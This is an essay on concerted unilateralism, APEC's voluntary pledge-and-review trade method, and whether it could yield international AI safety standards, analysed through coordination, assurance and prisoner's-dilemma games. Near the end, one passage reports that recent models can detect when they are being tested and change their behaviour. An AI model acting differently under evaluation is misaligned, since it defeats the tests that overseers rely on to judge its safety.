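# Concerted unilateralism and AI safety: whether voluntary, self-paced commitments can produce coordinated standards

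## What concerted unilateralism means and what it would have to do for AI

Concerted unilateralism is a way for governments to cooperate without a treaty. They agree on a common goal, and each then chooses its own measures and pace for pursuing it, with no legal obligation to the others. The phrase is associated with Asia-Pacific trade diplomacy in the 1990s. According to the lexicon entry *Concerted Unilateralism* (2007), the Japanese journalist Yoichi Funabashi traced it back to the International Monetary Fund, where it was a jibe about "big boys doing what they want to do". Asia-Pacific officials adopted the phrase and used it approvingly.

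Concerted unilateralism matters for artificial intelligence because governments already handle AI in a somewhat similar way. States still make the main international decisions about AI, as Natorski (2025) describes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They negotiate mostly soft law: declarations, codes and guidelines that they endorse without legal obligation. The record of such promises in other fields offers some evidence of whether they can produce common safety standards, and trade has the longest record.

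Most of that record comes from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), founded in 1989, whose 21 members include the United States, China, Japan and Russia. APEC describes itself as the only intergovernmental grouping that works to reduce trade barriers without requiring legally binding obligations from its members. In 1994, at Bogor in Indonesia, its leaders set the Bogor Goals of free and open trade and investment by 2010 for industrialised members and by 2020 for developing ones. Each member would choose its own route and report on it in an Individual Action Plan, under principles the leaders adopted in the 1995 Osaka Action Agenda.

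The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is older and legally quite different. Five governments founded it on 8 August 1967, and Timor-Leste became its eleventh member on 26 October 2025. It rests on a treaty, the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations*, and Article 5 requires members to comply with all obligations of membership. But ASEAN makes decisions by consensus, which needs the assent or at least the silence of every member. Article 5 refers serious breaches to Article 20, which contains the consensus rule, so enforcing members' legal duties depends on general agreement.

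### One tariff cut, made in different ways

Take a country that charges a 10 percent tariff on imported bicycles and is thinking of cutting it to 5.

The government could cut its tariff on bicycles. Buyers would benefit from lower prices, and local bicycle makers may benefit from the competition. This is unilateral action because the government consults nobody abroad and can raise the tariff again next year. Australia cut its tariffs in a similar spirit from 1973 on, including those on cars and clothing, as Sutton recounts in *Asia Pacific Regionalism in the 1990s* (2006).

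A government could instead offer to cut its bicycle tariff if a neighbour cuts its steel tariff. That is reciprocity, where each concession depends on a matching one. Australian ministers could talk this way too, as when the trade minister, Robert McMullan, promised in 1995 that "Australia will give nothing for nothing".

Governments usually write such bargains into a treaty, which makes it a breach of law to raise the tariff again. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a breach can lead to compensation or authorised retaliation. Bargaining is how governments agree on a cut, and a treaty holds them to it. People often confuse the two because they usually occur together, but APEC members tried reciprocal bargaining, sector by sector, in the late 1990s in a forum with no treaty obligations.

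Under a soft-law approach, trade ministers might instead sign a declaration that no bicycle tariff should exceed 5 percent, with the same limit for everyone and no legal force. Soft law is a loose category, and Guzman and Meyer report in *International Soft Law* that scholars have not agreed on whether it is coherent. Concerted unilateralism is a form of soft law, but plenty of soft law is neither concerted nor unilateral, since a declaration can prescribe the same conduct for every signatory and not provide for any review of the results.

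Concerted unilateralism most closely resembles pledge and review, in which each government sets its own target, say 5 percent by 2030, and reports its progress at fixed intervals. The best-known case is the Paris Agreement on climate change, a treaty that requires countries to pledge and report but lets each decide what to pledge. APEC members have no duty even to pledge or report, but they agreed on more about the goal, since the Bogor Goals gave every member an end point and a date. The two approaches are similar enough that one could fairly call APEC's system pledge and review without a treaty.

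Under concerted unilateralism, the government agrees with its neighbours that all of them should reach free trade by a given year. It decides for itself to cut its bicycle tariff to 5 percent now and puts that in its published plan. At the next joint review, officials from the other countries ask why it stopped at 5 and point to what they have done. It may or may not then cut further. Its cut never depended on theirs, and if it reverses the cut, they can complain but have no legal remedy. Yamazawa (1997), an economist who represented Japan in APEC's advisory Eminent Persons Group, identifies this consultation and joint monitoring as the "concerted" part in *Recent Developments of APEC*. The lexicon entry quotes a Chinese scholar who also wants the plans to follow common principles and be comparable, so that members can revise them and move in roughly the same direction.

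Free-riding complicates this version more than the others. WTO rules forbid members to cut tariffs only for favoured partners, outside a formal free trade area or customs union, so a voluntary cut on bicycles applies to imports from everywhere, including countries whose governments have done nothing. Yamazawa worried about this and wanted APEC to press the European Union to make similar cuts.

### What makes a commitment binding

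A commitment is binding when breaking it is a breach of law, even if nobody can punish the breach. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, sort international arrangements along three dimensions. Obligation means that the promise is subject to the rules and procedures of international law. Precision means that the text states unambiguously what the parties must do. Delegation means that the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. Strictly, only obligation makes a commitment binding, while precision and delegation determine how much the obligation amounts to in practice.

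Obligation, precision and delegation vary independently. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but still moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues stress that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty, so a voluntary commitment can still be precise.

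The Bogor Goals set exact dates but used the imprecise phrase "free and open," which specialists interpreted differently. Yamazawa took it to require the end of all tariffs and non-tariff barriers by 2020, while the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a body of officials, academics and business people, thought it also banned discrimination between members. Members disagreed about how firmly they had committed. Malaysia had an annex added to the Bogor Declaration to record that the dates were non-binding, whereas Australia treated the later Osaka principles as firm political commitments, much like agreements.

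The benefit of legal obligation is mainly reciprocity, according to PECC's *Feasibility Study on Bold Reforms* (2005), a draft written for a review of APEC's progress. A government that wants something in return for its concession will hesitate to rely on its partner's promise unless it can enforce that promise. Even without a court, a treaty partner that defaults risks its reputation and the collapse of a deal it benefits from. But governments promise less when they know that others can hold them to it and that backing out will be hard. PECC adds that some governments prefer voluntary commitments because they remain free to change their minds.

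### Participation, depth, compliance and effectiveness

Participation is who joins, and compliance is whether those who joined do what they promised. Neither matters much without depth. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

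Their example is a school orchestra. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm, so she goes to concerts and counts mistakes. The orchestra that lost three quarters of its rehearsals makes no more mistakes than the orchestra in the next district, and she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that it switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they commit to, and where each government writes its own promise, as in APEC, it chooses how hard the promise will be to keep.

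In the extreme case, suppose parliament had already voted to cut the bicycle tariff to 5 percent before the government pledged that rate to its neighbours. The government would deliver on time and report full compliance, but the pledge would not change the price of a bicycle. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) gives a similar example from the international whaling treaties. For most of the treaties' history, governments set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, although evidence has since emerged that the Soviet Union falsified its figures, and whaling hardly changed. Many former Soviet states later complied perfectly with environmental treaties because their factories had shut.

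An agreement is effective if it makes the problem smaller. Raustiala uses a more modest test, whether the agreement causes observable, desired changes in behaviour, because so many things affect a problem like pollution that nobody can reliably isolate the contribution of one rule. Both tests require a natural experiment or, failing that, a best guess at what governments would have done without the agreement. By either test, a commitment can be effective even if it is broken. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act, yet its days of excessive ozone fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999, and Raustiala credits the act with some of the improvement.

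Deeper commitments are harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent, would both gain from a mutual cut, and would each gain more by cheating on it. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of a permanent return to the old tariffs cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. This is only a model, but it explains why good compliance with modest promises is weak evidence about compliance with demanding ones.

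### Frontier AI and three kinds of safety standard

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because these models are general-purpose, one that helps a chemist or a programmer can also help someone who intends harm. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, governments named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern and warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Natorski).

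These risks cross borders easily. Someone in one country can use a model hosted in a second to break into computers in a third, and an engineered pathogen would spread wherever infected people travel. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make it work, can copy them and run the model anywhere with enough computing power. A government with strict rules therefore remains exposed to risks from developers elsewhere. It may also fear that its own developers will fall behind if they slow down and foreign ones don't.

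The term "AI safety standard" covers three different things, and arguments about voluntary cooperation go wrong when people switch between them.

A shared measurement method is an agreement about how to test. For AI, it might specify which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, and what score counts as dangerous when testing whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The agreement does not require anyone to act on the result. Abbott and colleagues list technical standards among the arrangements that are precise but not obligatory, and note that parties have reason to follow a coordination standard as long as they expect others to.

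A minimum safeguard is something a developer must do before release, just as a bicycle maker must fit working brakes before selling a bicycle. Examples include testing by outsiders, filters that block dangerous requests, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. Safeguards cost money and take time, but the developer can still release the product.

Governments might agree to limit AI development or release, so that nobody trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or releases one that fails a given test, until certain conditions hold. A country that complies gives up an advantage that a rival may then take, which makes this a collaboration problem.

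### The case for the voluntary method

Using concerted unilateralism for AI is a plausible idea. Ahead of the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, respondents to a PECC survey included managing AI risks among their suggested priorities for APEC's leaders, and PECC credits APEC's voluntary, non-binding method with a strong record of generating ideas for wider global discussions. To argue from that record that the method can go further and set standards, a supporter needs four premises.

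1. Governments that set, publish and jointly review their own commitments change what they do. APEC (2013) makes a claim of this kind about itself, that "compliance is achieved through discussion and mutual support", the support being economic and technical help. Yamazawa expected each government's offer to encourage the others. The Japanese trade official Hidehiro Konno spoke of liberalisation "on a peer pressure basis". The premise concerns effectiveness, so lower tariffs in APEC countries do not establish it unless the tariffs fell further or sooner than they would have without APEC.

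2. AI safety standards are the kind of problem for which that is enough. A tariff cut can pay for the country that makes it even if nobody follows, as Australian governments believed for two decades. Whether a safety standard pays in the same way is a separate matter, and the answer may differ between a common test, a safeguard before release and a cap on training.

3. Governments and companies are keeping the voluntary commitments they have already made on AI. This premise is about compliance, and it takes in companies because they build the models and have made promises of their own. A developer that promised only what it was already doing would count in its favour.

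4. A treaty would do no better, or would come too late. These are two claims, and a supporter needs only one of them. For the claim that it would do no better, Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, provide some backing: they accept that precise, binding rules with a third party to apply them have real advantages, but find that states and firms often prefer softer forms, which have significant advantages too. PECC's point about caution pulls the same way, since an enforceable AI treaty might contain only what its most reluctant party would sign. The claim about lateness is simpler. Treaties can take years to negotiate and ratify, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. Someone who thinks little of voluntary promises could accept it and back them anyway, for want of anything that would arrive sooner.

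## How APEC let each government set its own commitments

Whether governments change what they do when they publish and jointly review their own commitments depends on what they have to write down and how hard the other governments press them. APEC's leaders set the goal at Bogor in November 1994 and the procedure at Osaka a year later.

### The goal and the ground rules

The Bogor commitment takes up only a few lines of the leaders' declaration (APEC, 1994). Besides setting the deadlines of 2010 and 2020, the leaders agreed to try not to raise protection in the meantime, and to lower their barriers to the rest of the world as well as to one another. They did not list which members counted as industrialised. When APEC assessed the 2010 deadline, it counted five (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States), and eight developing members volunteered for the same assessment (White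 House, *Leaders' Statement on 2010 Bogor Goals Assessment*, 2010).

Much of the declaration came from the Eminent Persons Group, an advisory panel led by C. Fred Bergsten, a former US Treasury official. In its 1994 report, whose summary is reprinted in APEC (1995), the group proposed that members start liberalising trade by 2000 and finish by 2020. Advanced economies would take perhaps ten years, newly industrialised ones fifteen and developing ones twenty. The leaders kept the 2020 end date but dropped the separate schedule for newly industrialised economies.

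Ministers and senior officials worked out the method in close contact with PECC and with scholars brought together by the Australia-Japan Research Centre in Canberra, according to *Revamping APEC's Concerted Unilateral Liberalization* (Soesastro, 2015). The economist Peter Drysdale, who ran the centre, was among the method's main advocates, along with two other Australian economists, Ross Garnaut and Andrew Elek. The people who designed the method were not the ones who set the goal, which helps explain why such a bold goal had such an undemanding procedure.

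At Osaka the leaders adopted nine general principles, which take up less than two pages of APEC's *Osaka Action Agenda* (1995). Four of them largely determine how much freedom each government has.

Comparability is the closest the method comes to reciprocity. Members "will endeavor to ensure the overall comparability" of their efforts, allowing for how open each already is. But the leaders gave no way to measure comparability. If one country cuts its bicycle tariff from 60 percent to 30 and another cuts its own from 10 to 5, both have halved the tariff. The first has done far more for its buyers, but the second is still far more open, so officials could argue either way about which should do more.

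Under the standstill, members try not to increase protection, which goes slightly further than WTO law. WTO members promise not to raise any tariff above a set ceiling, but many developing countries charge much less than their ceilings allow, so they can lawfully make large increases that would go against the standstill.

Differentiated timetables mean that all members start together, contribute continuously and finish at different dates. The leaders set no interim targets, such as how far members should have got by 2000. Chia Siow Yue, a Singaporean economist who commented on Yamazawa's 1997 paper, argued that a target date without a schedule encourages industries to lobby for leaving everything to the end. ASEAN's free trade area had begun that way.

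The worst fight was over flexibility. Japan, the host, wanted special treatment for sensitive sectors, above all farming, and only South Korea, China and Taiwan supported it. O'Quinn (1995), in *Rescuing the Asia Pacific Trade Summit*, quoted the US ambassador to APEC, Sandra Kristoff, as saying that excluding sectors would "turn Bogor on its head". Yamazawa describes a last-minute compromise in which members would exclude no sector, but each could be flexible about how it liberalised. A government that wanted to keep its rice tariff could accept this because it did not have to lower the tariff until its final deadline.

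The members also loosened the principle of non-discrimination to accommodate US law, which made normal tariff treatment for China subject to yearly review. The United States therefore could not promise that treatment unconditionally, and China objected. Japan's trade minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, mediated, and the members agreed to "apply or endeavor to apply" the principle.

### What went into the plans

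Each Individual Action Plan covers 15 areas. Four deal with goods crossing the border (tariffs, non-tariff measures, customs procedures and rules of origin) and seven mainly with markets at home (investment, services, product standards, competition, public purchasing, intellectual property and deregulation). The other four are business travel, dispute mediation, information gathering, and carrying out the Uruguay Round, the global trade deal that created the WTO. For each area, the Osaka text has an objective, guidelines for individual action, and a list of joint actions. The tariff objective is to reduce tariffs "progressively", and the guidelines set no rates or amounts. Under the guidelines, each government should take trade trends into account, avoid undermining its cuts with "unjustifiable measures", and consider extending cuts made in smaller regional deals to all APEC members.

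The joint tasks went into Collective Action Plans, and some had much closer deadlines. Members were to have a model arrangement for recognising one another's tests of telecommunications equipment by the end of 1997, and an agreement to accept one another's test results under common energy standards by the end of 1999. They would also check in 2000 and 2005 how closely their national standards matched international ones. Governments were evidently readier to set dates for shared testing than for tariff cuts, which is unsurprising because accepting a foreign laboratory's results takes much less from a protected industry than opening its market does.

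All 18 APEC members at the time submitted individual plans to the 1996 meetings in the Philippines and began to implement them in January 1997. The plans were "rolling", meaning that members would discuss them, report progress each year and revise them voluntarily. The content varied widely. Indonesia, the Philippines, China and Chile announced big tariff cuts towards 2000. Thailand, Malaysia and South Korea gave no concrete figures, and Yamazawa suspected that they were unsure how much was expected of them under the new method. Twelve governments agreed to reduce or eliminate non-tariff measures and the other six agreed only to review them, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Trade and investment liberalisation* (1999).

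### China's plan and its reviewers

APEC introduced voluntary peer reviews of members' plans in 1997, put the plans online in 2000, and from 2001 commissioned an independent expert for each review.

China offered large tariff cuts in 1996, and its 1997 plan brought forward the removal of non-tariff measures. By its 2003–04 review, its plan had a chapter on each of the 15 areas. According to APEC (2004), other members then sent in questions about China's policies. Hank Lim, an economist at the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, studied the economy from October 2003 to April 2004 and spent five days in Beijing interviewing officials and regulators. His report was the background for a session, open to business representatives, in which Chinese officials answered other members' questions.

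Lim thought China had done "a remarkable job on tariffs" and in writing new trade rules, but said the real test was enforcement. Much work remained on intellectual property, government procurement and non-tariff barriers. Chinese officials acknowledged that enforcement mattered. When Lim's report went to APEC's trade ministers in Chile that June, China Daily (2004) reported that China had won praise, and that the United States, also under review, had escaped criticism for counter-terrorism laws that seemed to hinder trade. China Daily is a state newspaper and had reason to report favorably on China, but other accounts of the review are also favorable.

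China could then take the comments into account in its next plan or ignore them. Its next review took place in Cairns in June 2007, and the study again credited China with contributing greatly to the region's trade and investment environment (APEC, 2007).

Lim said that the plans "are not meant to be aggressive...or adversarial". Mignonne Chan, the expert on Peru's review, contrasted APEC's "gentler peer-pressure approach" with the WTO's own reviews of members' trade policies. The process did have some substance, since an outsider spent months on each report and twelve of the 21 members had been through it in the current round by July 2004. China's progress is poor evidence for the process, however, because Lim attributed part of that progress to China's joining the WTO in 2001. Some of what the reviewers admired was therefore compliance with a binding treaty.

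### The dispute over reciprocity

The Eminent Persons Group wanted APEC's members to get something in return for opening their markets, at least from non-members. Its 1994 formula recommended as much unilateral liberalisation as possible and an offer to extend APEC's cuts to non-members "on a mutually reciprocal basis", though each member could still extend its cuts unconditionally. At Bogor the leaders adopted the group's goal but refused to make the benefits conditional. The group also wanted stronger institutional arrangements, including a dispute mediation service and, in its 1995 report, a rule that members halve the time they took to carry out their Uruguay Round commitments.

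The economists Edward Lincoln and Kenneth Flamm made the fullest case against the leaders' choice in *Time to Reinvent APEC* (1997), where they called each cut a "unilateral gift". No member's offer depends on anyone else's, so each does best to offer little and hope the others offer a lot, and non-members can benefit without making cuts of their own. Lincoln and Flamm doubted that an American government could win support at home for lowering its remaining barriers on those terms, particularly while some Asian governments protected favoured firms through informal means that do not appear in tariff schedules.

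They proposed "open reciprocal regionalism" instead. Willing members would negotiate binding agreements that benefited only those who signed, and anyone inside or outside APEC could join later on the same terms.

The strongest practical argument against such negotiations was that most Asian governments would not have joined them. Yamazawa wrote that Asian countries would not accept a legalistic approach with punishments, and that turning APEC into a negotiating body would probably take several years. He also thought that threatening Europe with exclusion could split the world economy into two groups. It was also unclear whether the WTO's rules would permit a partly reciprocal APEC without a formal, binding agreement among all its members.

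Garnaut (1997), in *APEC, the WTO and Asia-Pacific Leadership for Global Trade and Investment Liberalisation*, made a more positive case. In the old trade rounds, governments treated each tariff cut as a concession to foreigners and relied on the United States to make the first big offers, which it could no longer be expected to do. Garnaut argued that Western Pacific governments were already cutting tariffs for their own reasons, as economists who believe a country gains from its own cuts would advise. A common end date and periodic checks on comparability would build on these cuts without requiring early concessions from the United States, which was already fairly open.

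The two sides mainly disagreed about how much governments already wanted to liberalise. If governments want to, Lincoln and Flamm's bargaining problem hardly arises, because a government that cuts tariffs for its own benefit does not need concessions in return. If they don't, Garnaut's method can achieve little. Garnaut's own account of the week before the 1996 summit was discouraging, with Japan hedging on agriculture and Australia, long the model of unilateral liberalisation, beginning to talk about reciprocity.

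In practice APEC adopted a compromise. Gary Hawke, quoted by APEC's business advisory council (ABAC), saw the design as an attempt to reconcile Asian consensus with North American insistence on reciprocity, and noted that some observers called it "soft reciprocity". It was soft because nobody could measure whether governments' commitments were comparable.

### "No name, no shame"

Critics faulted the plans almost immediately because many governments had filled them with commitments they had already made under the Uruguay Round. The economist P.J. Lloyd, whose 1999 paper the Australian Senate committee quoted, found that in the 1998 plans the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Malaysia offered no tariff cuts beyond their WTO commitments. Tariffs across the region were falling, but Lloyd argued that nobody could tell from the plans how much of the fall was due to APEC. Most U.S.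 and Japanese tariffs were already low, but the plans were supposed to show what each government would add.

Yamazawa found that only the short-term measures in the 1996 plans contained concrete policies with clear dates. For the medium and long term, governments restated the Bogor target or promised to review existing measures. In 1999 the business council still complained about "vague references to future plans to review policies". The plans also left out real reforms. PECC had evidence from other sources that governments had made more progress than they reported, and the business council asked them to list everything they were doing. Governments seem to have treated the plans as a formality, which is a worse sign for peer pressure than exaggerating their progress would have been.

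Yamazawa later described APEC's approach as "no name, no shame". In his chapter *Has APEC Achieved the Mid-term Bogor Goals?* (2011), he pointed out that the plans run to hundreds of pages on what governments have done and seldom mention what they have not. He compared this with the European Union, where the measures are legal obligations and officials openly score each country's implementation. He wanted APEC to move towards assessing each member objectively, though he accepted that it could not adopt the European system immediately.

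People on both sides of the reciprocity dispute had asked for something similar years before. Lincoln and Flamm thought APEC should at least set benchmarks and grade the plans every year. Garnaut, who expected the first plans to be "unimpressive", suggested that if they were not credible, APEC should abandon them and have independent experts measure how far protection had fallen since 1993. APEC went part of the way. It added tables to the plans showing each member's starting point, usually 1996, and its improvements since. After 2010 its research arm, the Policy Support Unit, wrote periodic progress reports and summarized each member's record in a dashboard of common indicators, such as its average tariff. Readers could now compare members easily, but APEC still attached no consequences to poor results.

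Another repair dealt with members who were not ready to move. At Bogor, and again at Osaka, the leaders agreed that those ready to start a cooperative arrangement could go ahead and let the others join later. In the Shanghai Accord of 2001, a package of reforms to APEC's procedures, they turned this into the "pathfinder" approach, under which a group of willing members could launch an initiative without waiting for all 21. This stops one reluctant government from holding up the rest, but it does not by itself solve the free-rider problem that worried Lincoln and Flamm. It suits arrangements that work only between participants, such as accepting one another's test results, because a country that stays out goes on paying for duplicate tests.

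## When a government gains by acting alone and when it needs others to act

In arguing for APEC's method, Garnaut assumed that a country gains from cutting its own tariffs whatever its neighbours do, and gains more if they cut theirs too. He and his Australian colleagues called this "prisoners' delight", after the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if neither had.

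In a prisoners' delight, governments don't strictly need a forum. PECC accepted that governments facing no obstacles "may well be content to liberalize unilaterally". APEC could still add timing and political cover. A trade minister facing angry bicycle makers can point to a date the whole region has agreed on, and if other countries cut their tariffs in the same year, exporters will be hiring while the bicycle makers lay people off.

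Garnaut had some evidence for this view. In late 1996 he counted China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Australia and New Zealand among the governments that would reach the Bogor target if they kept cutting trade barriers at the same pace. But he also described a struggling proposal by Jesus Estanislao, a Philippine trade analyst, for ASEAN's members to extend to the whole world the cuts they were making for one another. Indonesia and the Philippines argued for it, but Thailand held back. If each country gained from its own cuts, Indonesia and the Philippines had no economic reason to need Thailand to join them.

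The theory also assumes that the country is small. A country that buys a large share of the world's bicycles can use a tariff to push down the price foreign makers charge. Suppose it imports a million bicycles a year at $100 each and imposes a $10 tariff. Foreign makers cut their price to $94 to protect their sales, so buyers pay $104 and imports fall to 900,000. The government collects $9 million. Higher prices cost the country about $3.8 million, after subtracting its own bicycle makers' gains, so it ends up about $5 million ahead at the foreign makers' expense. If its trading partners treat its exports the same way, all of them can end up worse off and will need to negotiate a way out. APEC's members included the United States and Japan, then the two largest economies in the world.

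Even small countries face political obstacles to cutting tariffs alone. Bicycle makers know exactly what they would lose from a tariff cut, while each buyer would gain a few dollars and does not organise. Exporters are organised, but they have little reason to lobby for cuts at home unless markets open abroad. PECC thought it "most unlikely" that any government would open a highly sensitive sector without outside pressure, and doubted that peer pressure would be enough. Governments also keep tariffs as "negotiating coin" to trade away later, and some do not want their cuts to help a particular neighbour.

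A tariff cut can therefore make sense to an economist and still be a dilemma for the minister who has to get it through parliament. The second premise in the case for the voluntary method is that AI safety standards are the kind of problem it can handle. Whether that is true depends on how governments themselves count the gains and losses.

### Three kinds of problem

Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that international cooperation problems are not all prisoner's dilemmas, though writers on the subject often use that game. The differences between these problems determine whether an unenforced agreement will last.

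In this example, two governments, A and B, must each pick a test for AI models. The first number in each cell of the tables below is what A gets, and the second is what B gets. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Coordination | B uses test X | B uses test Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses test X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses test Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If government A prefers X and government B prefers Y, they may argue for a long time about which to use. Once they have settled on X, though, B only hurts itself by switching. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such arrangements self-enforcing, meaning that a government that leaves immediately harms itself, without anyone having to punish it. Guzman and Meyer add that any way of settling on a common choice will work here, and that a non-binding one may simply take less paperwork.

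Now suppose the two governments are deciding whether to make developers install safeguards before they release a model.

| Assurance | B requires safeguards | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires safeguards** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A does not** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. The best outcome for each government is that both require safeguards, and neither would then want to back out. The worst outcome for a government is to require them alone. If A thinks B will require safeguards with probability p, requiring them is worth 4p to A, and not requiring them is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). A should therefore require them only if p is at least two thirds. Two governments that both want safeguards can each decline to require them because neither is confident enough that the other will.

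The third table describes a limit on development.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could each have had 3 if neither had raced. Stein argues that governments in this position need ways to watch for cheating and to secure compliance.

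*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (2020) models two countries that each promise to add to their own emissions cuts in proportion to the other's. In the model, the cuts are deeper if at least one country is sure to keep its promise. If both are free to back out, as governments are under concerted unilateralism, the promises are "cheap talk" and emissions return to where they started.

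Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, finds that many environmental treaties rely on states to act voluntarily for the common good, some rely on cooperating states to punish free riders, and a few coordinate what states do. States struggle with voluntary restraint and enforcement, he finds, but coordinate fairly easily. This is encouraging for concerted unilateralism only where the problem is, or can become, one of coordination.

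### Shared test methods

Agreeing on a shared way to test AI models looks like the coordination game. Governments want results they can compare, and developers that sell in many countries would rather go through one set of tests than twenty. A government that quietly used a different test would mostly make it harder for itself to compare results.

Britain and the United States already test AI models together. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It included scores on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. The two institutes did not need a treaty for this, and it is hard to see what either would gain by withdrawing.

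AI tests also go out of date quickly, which is another reason to keep agreements about them informal. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that a model had for the first time completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. A treaty that named The Last Ones as the official test would have been obsolete within the year. Guzman and Meyer argue that governments choose soft law partly when they doubt that a current rule will suit future conditions, and AI testing is a clear example.

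Some tests fit the coordination game badly because governments have reasons not to share them. To find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, a government needs questions written by people who know how to do it. Showing those questions to a foreign government reveals what its scientists and intelligence agencies know. It also risks spoiling the test, since developers who see the questions can train on them.

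An online analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The downloadable models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The lag may be longer on the private tests because they measure different skills, or because developers tuned the downloadable models to the published questions.

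Governments could share the testing procedure and keep the questions to themselves, but they would then have to trust each other's results, which brings back the problem of assurance. With some models, even an honest tester's results are doubtful. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this.

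Governments will also find it harder to agree on a test if something expensive depends on the score. Suppose they decide to ban the release of any model that scores above 50 on a hacking test. Each will then push for a test on which its own developers' models score 50 or lower, so they will be bargaining over the limit while appearing to discuss measurement.

### Safeguards before release

If all the leading developers accept the cost and delay of safeguards, none loses many customers to the others, and the public is safer. If only one does, it loses business, and people who want help with a crime can go to a competitor. This is an assurance game if the gain from undercutting a careful rival is modest.

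The gain from skipping safeguards may be large. If a country whose developers skip them could take most of a careful rival's market, the 3 in the assurance table might become a 5, making the game a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri and co-authors (2025) describe governments that use their rules to compete with one another and companies that try to capture the rule-making. A government that regulates strictly risks losing business to laxer places, and one that writes rules unlike those elsewhere risks splitting up the market. They think this may push countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs, though they expect the high stakes to get in the way. APEC's pathfinder initiatives were similar clubs.

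Domestic benefits, by contrast, make a government more willing to act alone. Suppose safeguards are worth 1 extra to a government whatever happens abroad, because they protect its own public from fraud or dangerous medical advice. It is then willing to act even if the chance that the other government will act is only one in three. If the extra benefit is 2, it should require safeguards even if it is certain that nobody will follow. The game is then a prisoners' delight, and governments don't need an agreement, just as Australia didn't need one to cut its tariffs.

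Safeguards vary a good deal in how much they benefit the country that requires them. Developers have a commercial reason to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, which are their most valuable property, though they may spend less on security than the public would want. A filter against fraud protects customers and their neighbours. A filter that blocks help with making an engineered virus protects people everywhere, so the government that requires it gets only a small part of the benefit. This last kind of safeguard matters most for catastrophic risk, but governments have the least reason to require it alone.

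Where AI safeguards are an assurance problem, published plans and joint reviews like APEC's could be quite useful. They could help governments be sure of one another's preferences, which Stein suggests may be the only reason governments need arrangements such as extradition treaties.

However, the review would matter more than the plan. In the assurance table, a government that skips safeguards gets 3 if the other government adopts them and 2 if it doesn't, so it has reason to promise safeguards even if it plans to skip them. A promise alone is therefore weak evidence. An outsider who spends months finding out what developers do, as Hank Lim did with China's trade rules, would provide better evidence, and the outsider's lack of power to punish anyone would not matter much.

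### Limits on development

A limit on training or release is the hardest case. A country that keeps to it gives up scientific, commercial and military advantages, each of which is worth more to a rival if other countries are holding back. The 5 in the dilemma table reflects this.

For now, two governments competing to build powerful AI seem to be in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game. A government that believed a sufficiently powerful model would destroy its builders along with everyone else would not want to race, and if both governments believed this, they would be in an assurance game. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (2023) makes a similar point about climate change. If everyone knew that catastrophe began at 2°C, and that China and the United States both had to cut emissions to avoid it, each would want to cut as long as it was confident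 the other would. But the paper also reports work by Barrett and Dannenberg showing that uncertainty about the threshold turns the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows at what level of computing power or ability an AI model would become catastrophic, and governments do not even agree that such a level exists.

Two governments that face the dilemma repeatedly can still hold back, because each can threaten to race if the other does. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) treats the prospect of future dealings as one of the main things that make cooperation possible, along with the payoffs and the number of players.

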